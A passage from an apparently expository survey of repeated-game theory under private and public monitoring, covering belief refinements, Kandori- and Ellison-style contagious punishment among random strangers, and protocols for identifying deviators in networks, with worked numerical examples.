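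| Common conditional probability system (Merotto and Wolitzky) | Bayes' rule after every surprise | Yes | Yes |
| No signalling what you don't know (Fudenberg and Tirole) | A deviation reveals nothing that the deviator could not know | No | Yes |
| Plain consistency (Watson) | Bayes' rule separately for each independent part | No, if the analyst applies it here | Yes, with moderate use |
| Sequential equilibrium (Kreps and Wilson) | Limits of small independent mistakes | No | Yes |

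Bonanno's definition also allows a player to revive an explanation that he has already dropped. In an example from *Exploring the Gap between Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium and Sequential Equilibrium* (2016), a first player makes an unexpected move, and the others believe that it was b or c and not a. A second player, who cannot see which move it was, then also moves unexpectedly, and the next player now believes a and b are equally likely. Sequential equilibrium excludes this, because the second player is as likely to make his mistake after b as after a. The paper shows that Bonanno's definition comes closer to sequential equilibrium if it also requires that an additional move cannot change which of two earlier histories is more plausible.

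### When no signal proves a deviation

These differences don't affect equilibrium outcomes when the signals have full support, because every Nash equilibrium outcome is then also a sequential equilibrium outcome. The argument starts from any Nash equilibrium between Ann and Bob.

1. Consider a history in which Ann has followed her own strategy. Since every signal has positive probability, so does this history, and Bayes' rule gives her a belief about Bob's. Her continuation must already be a best reply, because otherwise she could raise her payoff in the whole game by changing her plan at this history.
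2. A history of Ann's can have probability zero only if it includes an action that her own strategy rules out. She knows that she took that action, and nothing she has seen proves that Bob has deviated. She can therefore work out the probabilities of his histories by Bayes' rule, using her actual actions and his equilibrium strategy.
3. At each of these histories, replace what Ann's strategy prescribes with a best reply, given her beliefs. Do the same for Bob.
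4. The replacements come into play only after a player's own deviation. Bob never sees proof that Ann has deviated, so he continues to believe that she has not, and his best replies stay the same. Play on the path does not change either.

The new strategies are sequentially rational. The beliefs are also limits of the beliefs players would hold if they made rare mistakes, since mistakes that become very rare barely change probabilities that were already positive. The result is a sequential equilibrium with the same outcome. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) uses the same replacement for messages. If a strategy has a player send a suboptimal message after his own deviation, one can substitute the best message, because the others never learn that he deviated.

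When signals are noisy, a plan that relies on an empty threat is usually not even a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob each plan to cooperate until they see a bad signal and then play P for ever. With independent errors of 10 per cent, at least one of them sees a bad signal in 19 per cent of the periods in which both cooperate, so they soon have to carry out the threat. If D and P are equally likely to produce a bad signal, Ann can play D instead of P and gain 1 in every period without changing the chance that Bob sees a bad signal. The plan is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although a similar one was under perfect monitoring.

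### After a player's own deviation

A player who has deviated knows something that the others do not. If signals are wrong 10 per cent of the time, Ann thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Bob saw a good signal if she cooperated, but only a 10 per cent chance if she defected. Her best reply can differ between the two cases even if she sees the same signal in both, because she expects Bob to react to what he saw.

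This makes equilibrium harder to check. The original plan may no longer be optimal for a player who has deviated, so deviating once and then returning to it may not be the most profitable deviation. The one-shot deviation principle is therefore useful only if the strategies also specify best replies after a player's own deviations. Otherwise the analyst must compare the plan with every longer sequence of deviations.

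The number of histories is another obstacle. With two actions and two signals, Ann has more than a million possible private histories after ten periods, and each may give her a different belief about Bob's. Phelan and Skrzypacz (2006), in *Private Monitoring with Infinite Histories*, simplify the problem for strategies with a finite number of states, such as "cooperating" and "punishing". Ann's history then affects her decision only through the probabilities she gives to Bob's states. Since her expected payoff is linear in these probabilities, it is enough to check her incentives at the most extreme beliefs she can hold in each of her own states. For example, if she always thinks Bob is between 20 and 90 per cent likely to be cooperating when she is cooperating, it is enough to check her incentives in that state at 20 and 90 per cent.

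Phelan and Skrzypacz also explain why the standard recursive methods fail here. After the first period, the continuation of a sequential equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on private information that may be correlated, rather than a sequential equilibrium of a new game. This private information becomes more complicated with every period.

### Public signals and private memories

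Public monitoring lies between perfect and private monitoring. The players see the same signals, but each remembers their own actions privately, so again no ordinary subgames start after the first period. The players can avoid this problem by using public strategies, which depend only on the public signals. If everyone uses one, no player's private memory affects what the others will do, and all the relevant information is common knowledge.

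A perfect public equilibrium consists of public strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every public history. Green and Porter's price wars are an example, since the firms react only to the market price. Mailath and Morris (2006) consider perfect public equilibrium the natural form of sequential rationality for public strategies and point out that it is fairly easy to check.

Restricting players to public strategies often rules out no equilibrium outcomes. In *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001) prove that in two-period games, if every public signal can occur whatever the players do and nobody randomises in the first period, each sequential equilibrium has the same outcome as some perfect public equilibrium. A player who deviates in the first period still expects the others to act as though he had not,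 so one of his best replies is to do what he would have done without deviating, which depends only on the signal.

When players randomise, private memories can be valuable. In another example from Mailath and colleagues, Ann chooses a row and Bob a column in each of two periods, and each player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs in the two periods.

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
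| **r₁** | 6, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **r₂** | 5, 6 | 1, 5 | 11, 0 | 11, 1 |
| **r₃** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

The only equilibrium of the one-period game has Ann mixing equally between r₁ and r₂, and Bob between s₁ and s₂, which gives each of them a payoff of 3. They would like to play r₃ against s₃ or s₄ in the first period, but Ann would gain 1 by switching to r₂. In a perfect public equilibrium they must play the one-period equilibrium in the second period after every signal, so Ann can't be punished for switching.

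Now suppose that a public signal follows the first period. It is always high if Ann plays r₂ against s₃, always low if she plays r₂ against s₄, and otherwise high or low with equal probability. In the first period Ann plays r₃ and Bob chooses s₃ or s₄ at random. In the second period Bob plays s₂ if he chose s₃ and the signal was high, or if he chose s₄ and the signal was low. Otherwise he plays s₁.

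If Ann plays r₃ as agreed, the signal tells her nothing about Bob's choice, so she thinks s₁ and s₂ equally likely in the second period and is willing to mix. If she plays r₂ instead, she gains 1 in the first period, but Bob always plays s₂ in the second, where she can then get at most 1 instead of 3. Bob does not know that he is punishing her. He still believes that she is mixing, and against that s₁ and s₂ each give him 3, so he is willing to play s₂. However, almost any small change to both the payoffs and the signal probabilities leaves only the perfect public equilibrium.

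In infinitely repeated games, Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, find that strategies that also depend on a player's own past actions can sometimes make better use of the public signal. *Private Strategy and Efficiency* constructs partnership games in which a private strategy comes close to the efficient payoff while every perfect public equilibrium stays close to the payoff of the one-period game. But once players condition on what only they know, they can no longer rely on a common history, and each must again form beliefs about the others' private histories.

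### Surprises from other players

The full-support argument fails when observation is accurate but partial, because a player may then see something that could only happen if someone else had deviated. Suppose Carol sees Bob's actions and Bob sees Ann's, both without error, and all three use grim trigger. In the second period, Carol sees Bob defect. Either Ann defected in the first period and Bob is punishing her, or Bob himself has deviated.

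Both explanations involve a single deviation, so even sequential equilibrium does not determine how Carol should weigh them. If Ann and Bob are equally prone to mistakes, each explanation has probability 1/2 in the limit. If Ann makes a mistake with probability ε and Bob with probability ε², Carol believes that Ann made the mistake with probability of about 1/(1 + ε), which is 99 per cent at ε = 0.01 and approaches 100 per cent as ε goes to zero. Reversing the two rates would lead her to blame Bob. If her strategy treats a cheat differently from a punisher, her action depends on these beliefs. Proofs for networks therefore add their own restrictions on beliefs, while contagious strategies respond in the same way to any defection.

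The freedom to choose beliefs can also make a punishment credible. Mailath and colleagues give a two-period game in which Ann, Bob and Carol each choose between two actions, here called working and resting. Carol always gains 9 by resting. Ann and Bob each prefer to rest if the other works and to work if the other rests. After the first period, all three learn exactly how many people worked, but not who.

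They plan for all three to work in the first period. In the second, Carol rests. Ann works and Bob rests unless the count was two, in which case each of them takes the action he or she did not take in the first period. If Carol rests in the first period while Ann and Bob work, the count is two, so Ann and Bob both rest in the second, which hurts Carol enough to deter her.

Ann knows that she worked, and believes that Bob rested and will now switch to working, so she wants to rest. Bob reasons in the same way about her. These beliefs are compatible with sequential equilibrium if Carol's mistakes are much rarer than theirs. If Carol makes a mistake with probability ε², and Ann and Bob each do so with probability ε, then at ε = 0.01 Ann is 99 per cent sure that it was Bob who rested, and she becomes certain as ε goes to zero. If everyone could see who had rested, the other two would have to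 play an equilibrium of the one-period game in the second period. The gap between Carol's payoffs in her best and worst equilibria of that game is less than 4, far short of the 9 that she gains.

This equilibrium disappears if every possible miscount has positive probability, however small. Ann and Bob can restore a version of it by each resting with probability 1/10 in the first period. A count of two then occurs on the equilibrium path, and since Carol's strategy is to work in that period with certainty, Ann and Bob blame each other by Bayes' rule.

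## Contagious punishment among strangers

Contagious strategies respond to every defection in the same way, so they suit groups of strangers, where nobody can identify a cheat. In the usual model, a random draw divides an even number N of players into pairs each period, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma. Players do not know whom they are playing or have played before, and they see only what happens in their own matches.

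Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a group of strangers can cooperate even if each member knows only his own experience. Under the contagion strategy, a player cooperates until a defection occurs in one of his own matches, and from then on he defects against everyone. A victim cannot retaliate against the culprit, but he can defect against others, who then do the same, until the defections reach the culprit.

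### How a defection returns to the deviator

Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan play the standard prisoner's dilemma in this way, and Ann defects against Bob in period 1. In period 2 both Ann and Bob defect. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, and Carol and Dan see no defection. Otherwise Ann meets one of Carol and Dan while Bob meets the other, and from period 3 all four defect.

| Period | Probability that only Ann and Bob defect | Probability that all four defect | Probability that Ann meets a cooperator |
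|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (only Ann defects) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| 4 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 2/27 |
| 5 | 1/27 | 26/27 | 2/81 |

Ann gets 2 whenever she meets a cooperator and 0 otherwise, so her average payoff is

(1 − δ) × 2 × (1 + 2δ/3 + 2δ²/9 + …) = 2(1 − δ)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ).

A player's payoff from defecting is at most 1, her payoff from cooperating, when δ is at least about 0.686. With a fixed partner, the threshold was 1/2 because retaliation was immediate.

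For a group of any size, the contagion strategy is a Nash equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1. *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) points out that every cooperator who meets a defector becomes a defector, so Ann can exploit each of the others at most once. Her total gain from defecting is therefore limited, while cooperation would have given her 1 in every period forever.

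### Why Bob may not want to spread it

Ann fears contagion because she expects Bob to start defecting in period 2. In the standard game with four players, he does prefer to defect then. Cooperating once more would lower his payoff in that period by 1, whoever he meets, and would gain him only a chance to exploit a cooperator later, which is worth at most 4/9.

A smaller temptation can change this. Let g be what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and l what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. Both are 1 in the standard game. If both are instead 0.2, a lone defector gets 1.2 and the cooperator gets −0.2, and the contagion strategy deters Ann whenever δ is at least 1/3.

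If Ann defected against Bob in period 1, he has good reason to think that she acted alone and that Carol and Dan are still cooperating. If so, he will meet Ann with probability 1/3 and a cooperator with probability 2/3. We compare defecting from now on with cooperating once more and defecting afterwards.

| In period 2 Bob meets | Probability | If he defects | If he cooperates once more |
|---|---|---|---|
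| the offender | 1/3 | gets 0; two defectors next period | gets −0.2; two defectors next period |
| a cooperator | 2/3 | gets 1.2; four defectors next period | gets 1; three defectors next period |

Cooperating costs Bob 0.2 in either case. If he meets a cooperator, however, it leaves one player who has not yet met a defection. Bob will meet that player in period 3 with probability 1/3 and get 1.2 by defecting, an expected 0.4. Seen from period 2, the gain from cooperating is

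2/3 × δ × 0.4 ≈ 0.267δ,

which exceeds 0.2 when δ is above 0.75. At δ = 0.9, Bob's average payoff is 0.1183 if he cooperates once more and 0.1143 if he starts punishing at once. The difference is small, but it means that the contagion strategy is not a sequential equilibrium at any δ above 0.75. Patience makes the threat more frightening to Ann, but it also makes Bob less willing to carry it out.

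Bob's choice depends on how many people he thinks are already defecting. Suppose he first meets a defection in period 2, and that each player is equally likely to make a first mistake in either period. His partner may have just made that mistake, or one of the two players Bob did not meet in period 1 may have made it then. In the second case, Bob meets a defector in period 2 with probability 2/3. The two possibilities have relative weights of 1 and 2 × 2/3 = 4/3, so Bob thinks it 57 per cent likely that the defection began in period 1. If it did, the other three players will all defect from now on, and cooperating would lower his payoff by 0.2 with no benefit. At δ = 0.9 he is willing to punish if he thinks the probability of this earlier start is at least 1/6.

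In period 1, Bob has no earlier mistake to suspect. Weak PBE would hide the problem by letting him believe that Carol and Dan happened to defect in the same period as Ann. Sequential equilibrium excludes that belief because it treats the players' mistakes as independent.

### Raising the cost of forgiveness

Kandori's remedy is to require that l, the loss from cooperating against a defector, be large enough that Bob will not risk cooperating when he might meet the offender. Raising l does not weaken deterrence, since players who always meet cooperators never suffer this loss, and neither do players who always defect. With four players and g = 0.2, an l of 0.4 makes Bob willing to punish at every δ.

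Larger groups may need a much larger l, because Bob meets the one offender with probability only 1/(N − 1). Camera and Gioffré prove that an l of N − 2 times the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection is always enough. With the payoffs used here, that is 2 for four players and 98 for a hundred. A smaller l can also be enough, as in the standard game, where an l of 1 is enough for four players. Still, in *Lecture 16*, Pei (2023) criticises Kandori's condition because the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

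### Softening the punishment

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, changes the punishment without changing the payoffs. Suppose everyone sees a public random number at the end of each period. With probability 1 − q, its value triggers an amnesty, and all players go back to cooperating. With probability q, any contagion continues.

Later periods of contagion now matter only if no amnesty has come first, so the conditions for Ann and Bob are the same as before, with qδ in place of δ. In the game with g = l = 0.2, Ann cooperates if qδ is at least 1/3, and Bob punishes if it is at most 3/4. At δ = 0.9, any q between about 0.37 and 0.83 satisfies both. With q = 0.8, for example, Ann gets only 0.84 by defecting. Bob still loses 0.2 by cooperating once more, but now expects to gain only 0.192.

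Ellison proves that a suitable q exists for every prisoner's dilemma and every number of players, if δ is high enough. He sets q so that a player is indifferent about being the first to defect. An additional defector does less damage when others are defecting, because he matters only if he reaches people whom the others would not have reached by then. A player who is indifferent about starting a contagion therefore strictly prefers to join one. In the example, Ann is indifferent when qδ = 1/3, since by defecting she gains 0.2 now and loses 0.2 later. Bob, who knows that Ann is already defecting, loses only 0.089 later if he defects.

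Ellison also shows that players can do without the public random number by dividing the game into several interleaved games. With three, periods 1, 4, 7 and so on form one game, periods 2, 5, 8 and so on another, and the rest a third. Each player keeps a separate memory for each game, so if someone defects against him in period 2, he defects in periods 5, 8 and so on but carries on as before in the other two games.

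Three periods pass between successive rounds of the same game, so the effective discount factor is δ³. At δ = 0.9 this is 0.729, which is high enough to deter Ann and low enough for Bob to punish. With two games it would be 0.81 and Bob would not punish, but any number of games from three to ten works. At δ = 0.99 the players would need at least 29 games. Theorists also split play into separate games when private signals are noisy.

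### Large groups, mistakes and bad types

Early in a contagion, most defectors meet cooperators, so the number of defectors roughly doubles each period. The contagion reaches a thousand people in about ten periods and a million in about twenty. If Ann gets 2 a period for that long and nothing afterwards, deterring her in the standard game requires a δ of roughly 0.93 with a thousand players and 0.97 with a million.

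Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, gives the general condition that contagion strategies remain a Nash equilibrium as the population grows if

(1 − δ) log N → 0.

As N grows, players must become patient fast enough to care about payoffs after a delay proportional to log N. The same condition is enough for Ellison's softer version to remain a sequential equilibrium. If δ stays fixed while N grows, the equilibrium breaks down because the punishment reaches the deviator too late to deter the deviation.

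Mistakes are a greater problem in large groups. Under Kandori's strategy, a single accidental defection eventually ends cooperation for everyone. If each of four players defects by accident in 1 per cent of periods, the first accident comes after about 25 periods on average. With an amnesty probability of 0.2, the punishment that follows an accident lasts four periods on average rather than forever. Ellison proves that a slightly harsher version of his strategy remains an equilibrium if accidents are independent and rare enough, and that payoffs approach those of full cooperation as accidents become rarer. Wolitzky points out that the proof fixes the number of players before making accidents rare, so it does not cover a growing population in which the total number of accidents stays the same.

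Players who always defect are harder to deal with than accidents, because an amnesty does not change their behaviour. A player who has met many defections may conclude that the group contains many such people and stop cooperating even after an amnesty. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that anonymous players almost always defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if some of them may be committed to a single action, provided that the distribution of the number of such players is smooth enough. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) show that cooperation remains impossible even among identifiable players if (1 − δ)√N → ∞, where δ is the discount factor and N is the number of players.

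Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, concludes that large communities need sanctions aimed at particular people, based on extensive information and communication. Online marketplaces supply some of that information through ratings. But Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, finds that players who can add or remove signals in their own records almost never cooperate if they expect to live long enough.

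### When punishing is costly

Contagion works in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is the best action in any single meeting, so punishers gain something by punishing. In other games, punishing may bring them no gain. Pei gives an example in which a buyer decides whether to trust a seller, who chooses high or low effort.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
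| **Low effort** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A buyer who meets low effort in the first period believes that nearly all the other sellers are still making an effort. If she stops trusting, she gets 0 in her next match, where trusting would probably have given her 1, so even an impatient buyer would rather not punish.

*Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) solves this by delaying the punishment. For a long first phase, sellers make high effort and buyers trust them. In a shorter second phase, sellers make low effort and buyers still trust them. After that, sellers return to high effort and buyers continue to trust them. A buyer who is cheated in the first phase keeps trusting sellers until the second. Every seller is then making low effort, so she raises her payoff from −1 to 0 by withdrawing her trust. Because she believes that the cheating began in the first period, she also expects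 it to have spread by then, so her own decision makes little difference to what follows. The construction works only if the community is large enough and every player does better than in the equilibrium of distrust.

### A folk theorem without contagion

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, remove these restrictions. They prove the folk theorem for sequential equilibrium in any population of at least four players, provided that the whole population's payoffs satisfy full dimensionality, as they do for almost all stage games. The payoffs may be unequal, so one player may be allowed to defect while the others must cooperate. The players have no records, cheap talk or public random numbers.

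Contagious punishment lowers everyone's payoff together. Deb and colleagues instead adjust each player's future payoff separately, so that the group can punish an offender and compensate the players who lost payoff by punishing him. This requires the players to pool what they have seen, and they can communicate only through their actions.

Suppose Ann wants to send Bob, Carol and Dan a message that is either 1 or 0. To send 1, she plays D for T periods and then C for T periods. To send 0, she reverses the order. The others all play C. A receiver who sees D only in the first half reads the message as 1, and one who sees D only in the second half reads it as 0. A receiver who sees D in both halves or in neither treats the message as an error. With four players and T = 20, the chance that a given receiver never meets Ann in a given half is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003. Anyone who tries to change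 the message by playing D will almost certainly cause only errors, which lead to punishment for everyone.

The other players' reports together reveal what any one player did, even though nobody knows who met whom. Suppose Bob reports that he played C and saw D, while Carol and Dan each report that they played C and saw C. Players meet in pairs, so the number in the whole group who both played C and saw C must be even. Carol and Dan make two, so Ann cannot be a third. Somebody played the D that Bob saw, and it must have been Ann. The players choose at random which past period to report on, so nobody knows in advance which of his actions the others will check.

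The players must also have no reason to exploit what they learn while messages are being sent. Deb and colleagues consider a receiver who sees D in every period of the first half. Since only one person can meet the sender at a time, she would conclude that nobody else had received the message, and she might exploit this. Deb and colleagues therefore have each player occasionally jam the messages by playing D when he should play C. The receiver then thinks it far more likely that somebody is jamming. In that case the others have probably noticed errors too, so her apparent advantage largely disappears.

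These strategies require much more patient players than contagion does. Deb and colleagues consider their construction too complicated to describe how people behave, and present the theorem as a benchmark for what is possible with so little information.

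## Finding the deviator in a network

Contagion punishes everyone because strangers cannot tell who defected first. Players with fixed neighbours who can exchange messages can instead try to identify the deviator and punish that player. To do this, they need evidence that distinguishes one suspect from another, and most of it comes from people who might gain by lying.

### One clue and two suspects

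*Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) gives an example in which no exchange of messages can identify the deviator. Ann, Bob, Carol, Dan and Eve form a ring in that order, and each sees only his or her own payoff. Bob gets 1 if Ann and Carol choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Ann's and Carol's payoffs depend on their own actions and on Bob's.

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
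|---|---|---|
| **Ann gets, if she plays C** | 0 | 2 |
| **Ann gets, if she plays D** | 0 | 6 |
| **Carol gets, if she plays C** | 2 | 0 |
| **Carol gets, if she plays D** | 6 | 0 |

Suppose they agree that Ann and Carol will always play C while Bob chooses between C and D with equal probability. All three then get 1 on average. Bob can hold Ann to 0 by playing C and Carol to 0 by playing D, so a folk theorem would have to include this outcome. Dan and Eve cannot act as witnesses, because their payoffs depend only on their own two actions.

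Now suppose Ann, rather than Carol, secretly chooses at random. Bob's payoff becomes 1 or 0 with equal probability, just as it would if Carol did. Ann can also send the messages she would have sent if Carol had deviated, so Bob must react the same way to both deviations. Let b be the discounted share of periods in which he then plays C. Ann gets 4 on average when he plays D and nothing when he plays C, so her deviation is worth 4(1 − b). Carol's would be worth 4b. To deter Ann, b must be at least 3/4, but Carol could then get at least 3 by deviating. At every discount factor, one of them gains by deviating, so the outcome cannot be supported even in a Nash equilibrium.

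If Eve's payoff rose slightly whenever Ann played D, Eve would know whether Ann had deviated and could tell Bob, but she might lie. Laclau solves this by having deviators confess. If Ann has deviated and Eve claims to have noticed nothing, Ann's confession and Carol's claim of innocence outweigh Eve's word.

### Suspects, confessions and a majority

Laclau turns this into a general protocol for games in which any change in a neighbour's action changes a player's payoff, as when firms' profits depend on their rivals' output. In every period, all players publicly announce whom they consider innocent of deviating in the previous period.

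- A player who noticed nothing names himself and his neighbours.
- A player whose payoff was not what he expected names everyone except his neighbours.
- A player who deviated names everyone except himself.

Two mentions are enough to clear a player, and anyone with fewer is a suspect. The players ignore announcements of any other kind.

Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan stand in a line in that order, so Ann's only neighbour is Bob and Dan's only neighbour is Carol. The table shows whom each of them names in four cases.

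| | Bob deviates | Ann deviates | Nobody deviates, but Bob reports a deviation | Nobody deviates, but Ann reports a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann names** | Ann, Carol, Dan | Bob, Carol, Dan | Ann, Bob | Ann, Carol, Dan |
| **Bob names** | Ann, Carol, Dan | Bob, Dan | Bob, Dan | Ann, Bob, Carol |
| **Carol names** | Ann, Carol | Bob, Carol, Dan | Bob, Carol, Dan | Bob, Carol, Dan |
| **Dan names** | Carol, Dan | Carol, Dan | Carol, Dan | Carol, Dan |
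| **Fewer than two mentions** | Bob | Ann | Ann | nobody |

If Bob deviates, nobody names him. A single false announcement in the next period could give him one mention, which is not enough to clear him, and the other three players would still have at least two mentions each.

The confession matters when a witness lies. Suppose Ann deviates and Dan then pretends that Carol did, by naming everyone except her. Without Ann's confession, only Carol would name herself, and she would be a suspect too. Ann loses nothing by confessing, since the others will suspect her anyway. Laclau notes that she can also have a reason to confess if the players later give her half the punishers' bonus.

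When Bob falsely reports a deviation, innocent Ann becomes the suspect. Carol and Dan hear the same announcements they would hear if Ann had deviated and refused to confess. They cannot tell whether Ann or Bob is at fault, so the players punish both. Bob holds Ann to her minmax payoff while Ann and Carol hold him to his. This is possible because Bob is Ann's only neighbour, so nobody has to punish both at once. The players punish the pair even when Bob is the only suspect, because he might otherwise lie to get whichever of the two punishments he prefers. Ann's false report in the last column leaves everybody cleared, so the players ignore it.

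The players also use announcements to monitor the punishers, who may have to randomise and whose actions nobody sees. Each player announces his action as he takes it, and his neighbours check the announcement against their own payoffs. The players can then adjust each punisher's later reward to what he did, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's construction for perfect monitoring.

### Too many links

For this class of games, Laclau proves that the folk theorem for PBE holds exactly when no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. If Bob suspects that either Ann or Carol deviated, someone must be a neighbour of only one of them to be able to say which. The line of four and the ring of five satisfy this condition. The ring of four does not, because Ann and Carol both have Bob and Dan as neighbours. Where two players share all their neighbours, Laclau uses payoffs like those in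 the first example to construct a game in which the folk theorem fails.

An additional link can therefore do harm. If everyone's payoff depends on everyone's action, all players notice a deviation but each suspects everybody else. The published version, *Communication in repeated network games with imperfect monitoring* (Laclau, 2014), adds that the folk theorem holds on any network if the payoff functions satisfy a condition called joint pairwise identifiability. *Repeated Games and Networks* (Nava, 2015) explains this condition as requiring that players who detect a deviation among their neighbours can also tell who deviated.

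### When news travels only from neighbour to neighbour

If players see their neighbours' actions, the neighbours know at once who deviated and the problem is to convince everyone else. Nava describes the classic result, which Ben-Porath and Kahneman proved in 1996. If players can make announcements to the whole group and at least two others observe each player, every feasible payoff above the minmax level is close to a sequential equilibrium payoff when the players are patient. With two observers, everyone can hear when their reports conflict, and the group can penalise both.

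The penalty for conflicting reports can itself give players reasons to misreport. *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring* (Laclau 2012) gives an example with four players who can talk only to their neighbours. Every pair is linked except Ann and Carol. Suppose the players are already punishing Bob. He may prefer the mild penalty for conflicting reports to his current punishment, and so accuse Ann falsely. To prevent this, the players restart his punishment if he accuses her and Dan does not. But then Dan, who may profit from punishing Bob, has a reason to keep quiet when Ann really has deviated. The players therefore reward Dan for reporting her.

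This works because everyone hears both Bob and Dan. Without the link between those two, the four players would form a ring, and neither Bob nor Dan would know whether the other's report conflicted with his own. When conflicts between reports are not public, sending the news by several routes and taking a majority may also fail. Laclau, Renou and Venel (2020), in *Robust communication on networks*, consider three separate routes, each with two intermediaries. Suppose Carol receives the message x by the first route, y by the second and z by the third. The sender may have sent z, with somebody on the first route changing it in the first stage and somebody on the second route changing it in the second stage. Or the sender may have sent x, with somebody on the third route changing it in the first stage and somebody on the second route changing it in the second stage. Each explanation needs only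 one liar per stage, so Carol cannot choose between them.

Benso adapts the solution that Laclau and colleagues found for a single sender and receiver. He proves that, when players' payoffs can be raised and lowered separately, the PBE folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected. A network is 2-connected if removing any single player leaves it connected or, equivalently, if any two players lie on a common ring.

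Benso credits the "only if" part to Renault and Tomala, who in the 1990s studied players who see their neighbours' actions. On the line of four, Carol and Dan learn about Ann only through Bob, so they cannot tell whether Ann defected or Bob invented the defection. In Laclau's games they could punish both, but in Benso's every player's action may affect everyone's payoff, and punishing Ann may reward Bob. The line of four therefore meets Laclau's condition but not Benso's, while the ring of four meets Benso's but not Laclau's.

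### Keys and blocks in a ring of five

Suppose the five players are again in a ring, and Ann defects in period 0. Bob and Eve see it, but Carol and Dan do not. In every period, each player sends a message to both of his neighbours together, with a new random number between 0 and 1 as an authentication key. Bob and Eve report in their messages that Ann defected in period 0.

Carol needs a way to check the report she hears from Bob. Ann hears the same message with the same key. If Bob's report were false, Ann would send his key to Carol through Eve and Dan as proof that he had lied, and Carol could compare it with the key she had from Bob. Dan cannot invent this proof, because he never hears Bob's key and has no chance of guessing it. The method requires Bob to send one message that both neighbours know they share. Laclau and colleagues point out that with purely private messages, reliable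 communication is impossible even in a ring of four.

The players divide time into blocks of seven periods. At the end of a block, Carol accepts Bob's report if he has sent it in four periods and Dan has not brought her, by the fourth of these, the key that Bob used in the first. Proof of a lie takes three steps to travel from Ann to Carol, so it arrives by the time of Bob's fourth report. Benso assumes that at most one player lies in each period, so if Bob lies in all four, Ann, Eve and Dan are honest in those periods and the proof reaches Carol. She therefore never accepts a false report.

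In general, let n′ be the number of players on the longest ring in the network. A listener needs n′ − 1 identical reports, a block lasts 2n′ − 3 periods, and there are n′ − 3 blocks, one for each player on the ring who did not see the deviation. The total delay is

L = 1 + (n′ − 3)(2n′ − 3).

| Players on the longest ring | Reports needed | Length of a block | Number of blocks | Delay L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
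| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 15 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 28 |
| 10 | 9 | 17 | 7 | 120 |

In the ring of five, the blocks cover periods 1 to 7 and 8 to 14, and the players continue the agreed play until they start to punish Ann in period 16. At δ = 0.9, a payoff in period 16 counts for 19 per cent as much as one in period 0, and at δ = 0.99 it counts for 85 per cent as much, so the delay matters less the more patient Ann is.

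After the punishment, the players need the protocol again because each punisher's reward depends on his actions, which only his neighbours saw. In the first L periods of the reward phase, everyone passes on what his neighbours did. The punishers then receive their bonuses as in Fudenberg and Maskin's construction.

### A liar who stands between two witnesses

Benso also has to show that Carol or Dan learns of Ann's defection, so he counts the lies needed to prevent this. Bob can keep Carol from learning by not reporting the defection, and Ann can do so by passing on Bob's key as though he had lied. Together they must lie in at least four periods of the block. Similarly, Eve and Ann must lie in at least four periods to keep Dan from learning. Benso adds the two numbers to get eight. Since a block has only seven periods and at most one player lies in each, he concludes that either Carol or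 Dan must learn of the defection.

This sum counts Ann twice. In the first block she is next to both witnesses, so she can pass on both their keys in the same period. Suppose everyone else is honest, and in each of periods 2 to 5 Ann passes on the keys that Bob and Eve used one period earlier. Bob's keys travel through Eve and Dan to Carol, while Eve's travel through Bob and Carol to Dan. Each key arrives three periods after its first use, in time to discredit every set of four reports in the block. Carol and Dan therefore learn nothing. Ann can do the same in the second block, so under the learning rule as Benso states it, she can defect and then prevent the others from uniting against her.

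Laclau ran into this difficulty in her paper on four players, so she left the ring of five open. If Bob's key reaches Carol through Dan, she cannot tell whether Bob lied or Ann lied about him. In a ring of four, Carol hears from both of Ann's neighbours, and Laclau's rule has her believe them whenever they agree, whatever Ann says. In a ring of five, Carol hears from only one of Ann's neighbours, and Dan hears from the other. A rule that let Carol and Dan compare what they have heard might repair the proof, so Benso's theorem may well be true. But his counting argument doesn't establish it for rings of five or more.

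### What credible punishment adds

For Nash equilibrium, the analyst can assume that everyone else will report Ann truthfully and then punish her. Renault and Tomala's problem was also easier because, as Nava explains, their players do not discount the future, so they can spend any finite number of periods passing messages through their actions without lowering their long-run payoffs.

Sequential rationality requires that Bob be willing to report the deviator and that Eve be willing to pass on the evidence. Either may lie in a later period, so a protocol has to work even if a different player lies in each period. Computer scientists had long studied reliable communication on networks, but Laclau and colleagues note that this work assumed a fixed set of corrupted participants.

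Punishers receive a bonus to make punishment credible, so a player may now gain by reporting a deviation that never happened. Benso therefore needs a separate proof that nobody can ever come to believe a false report.

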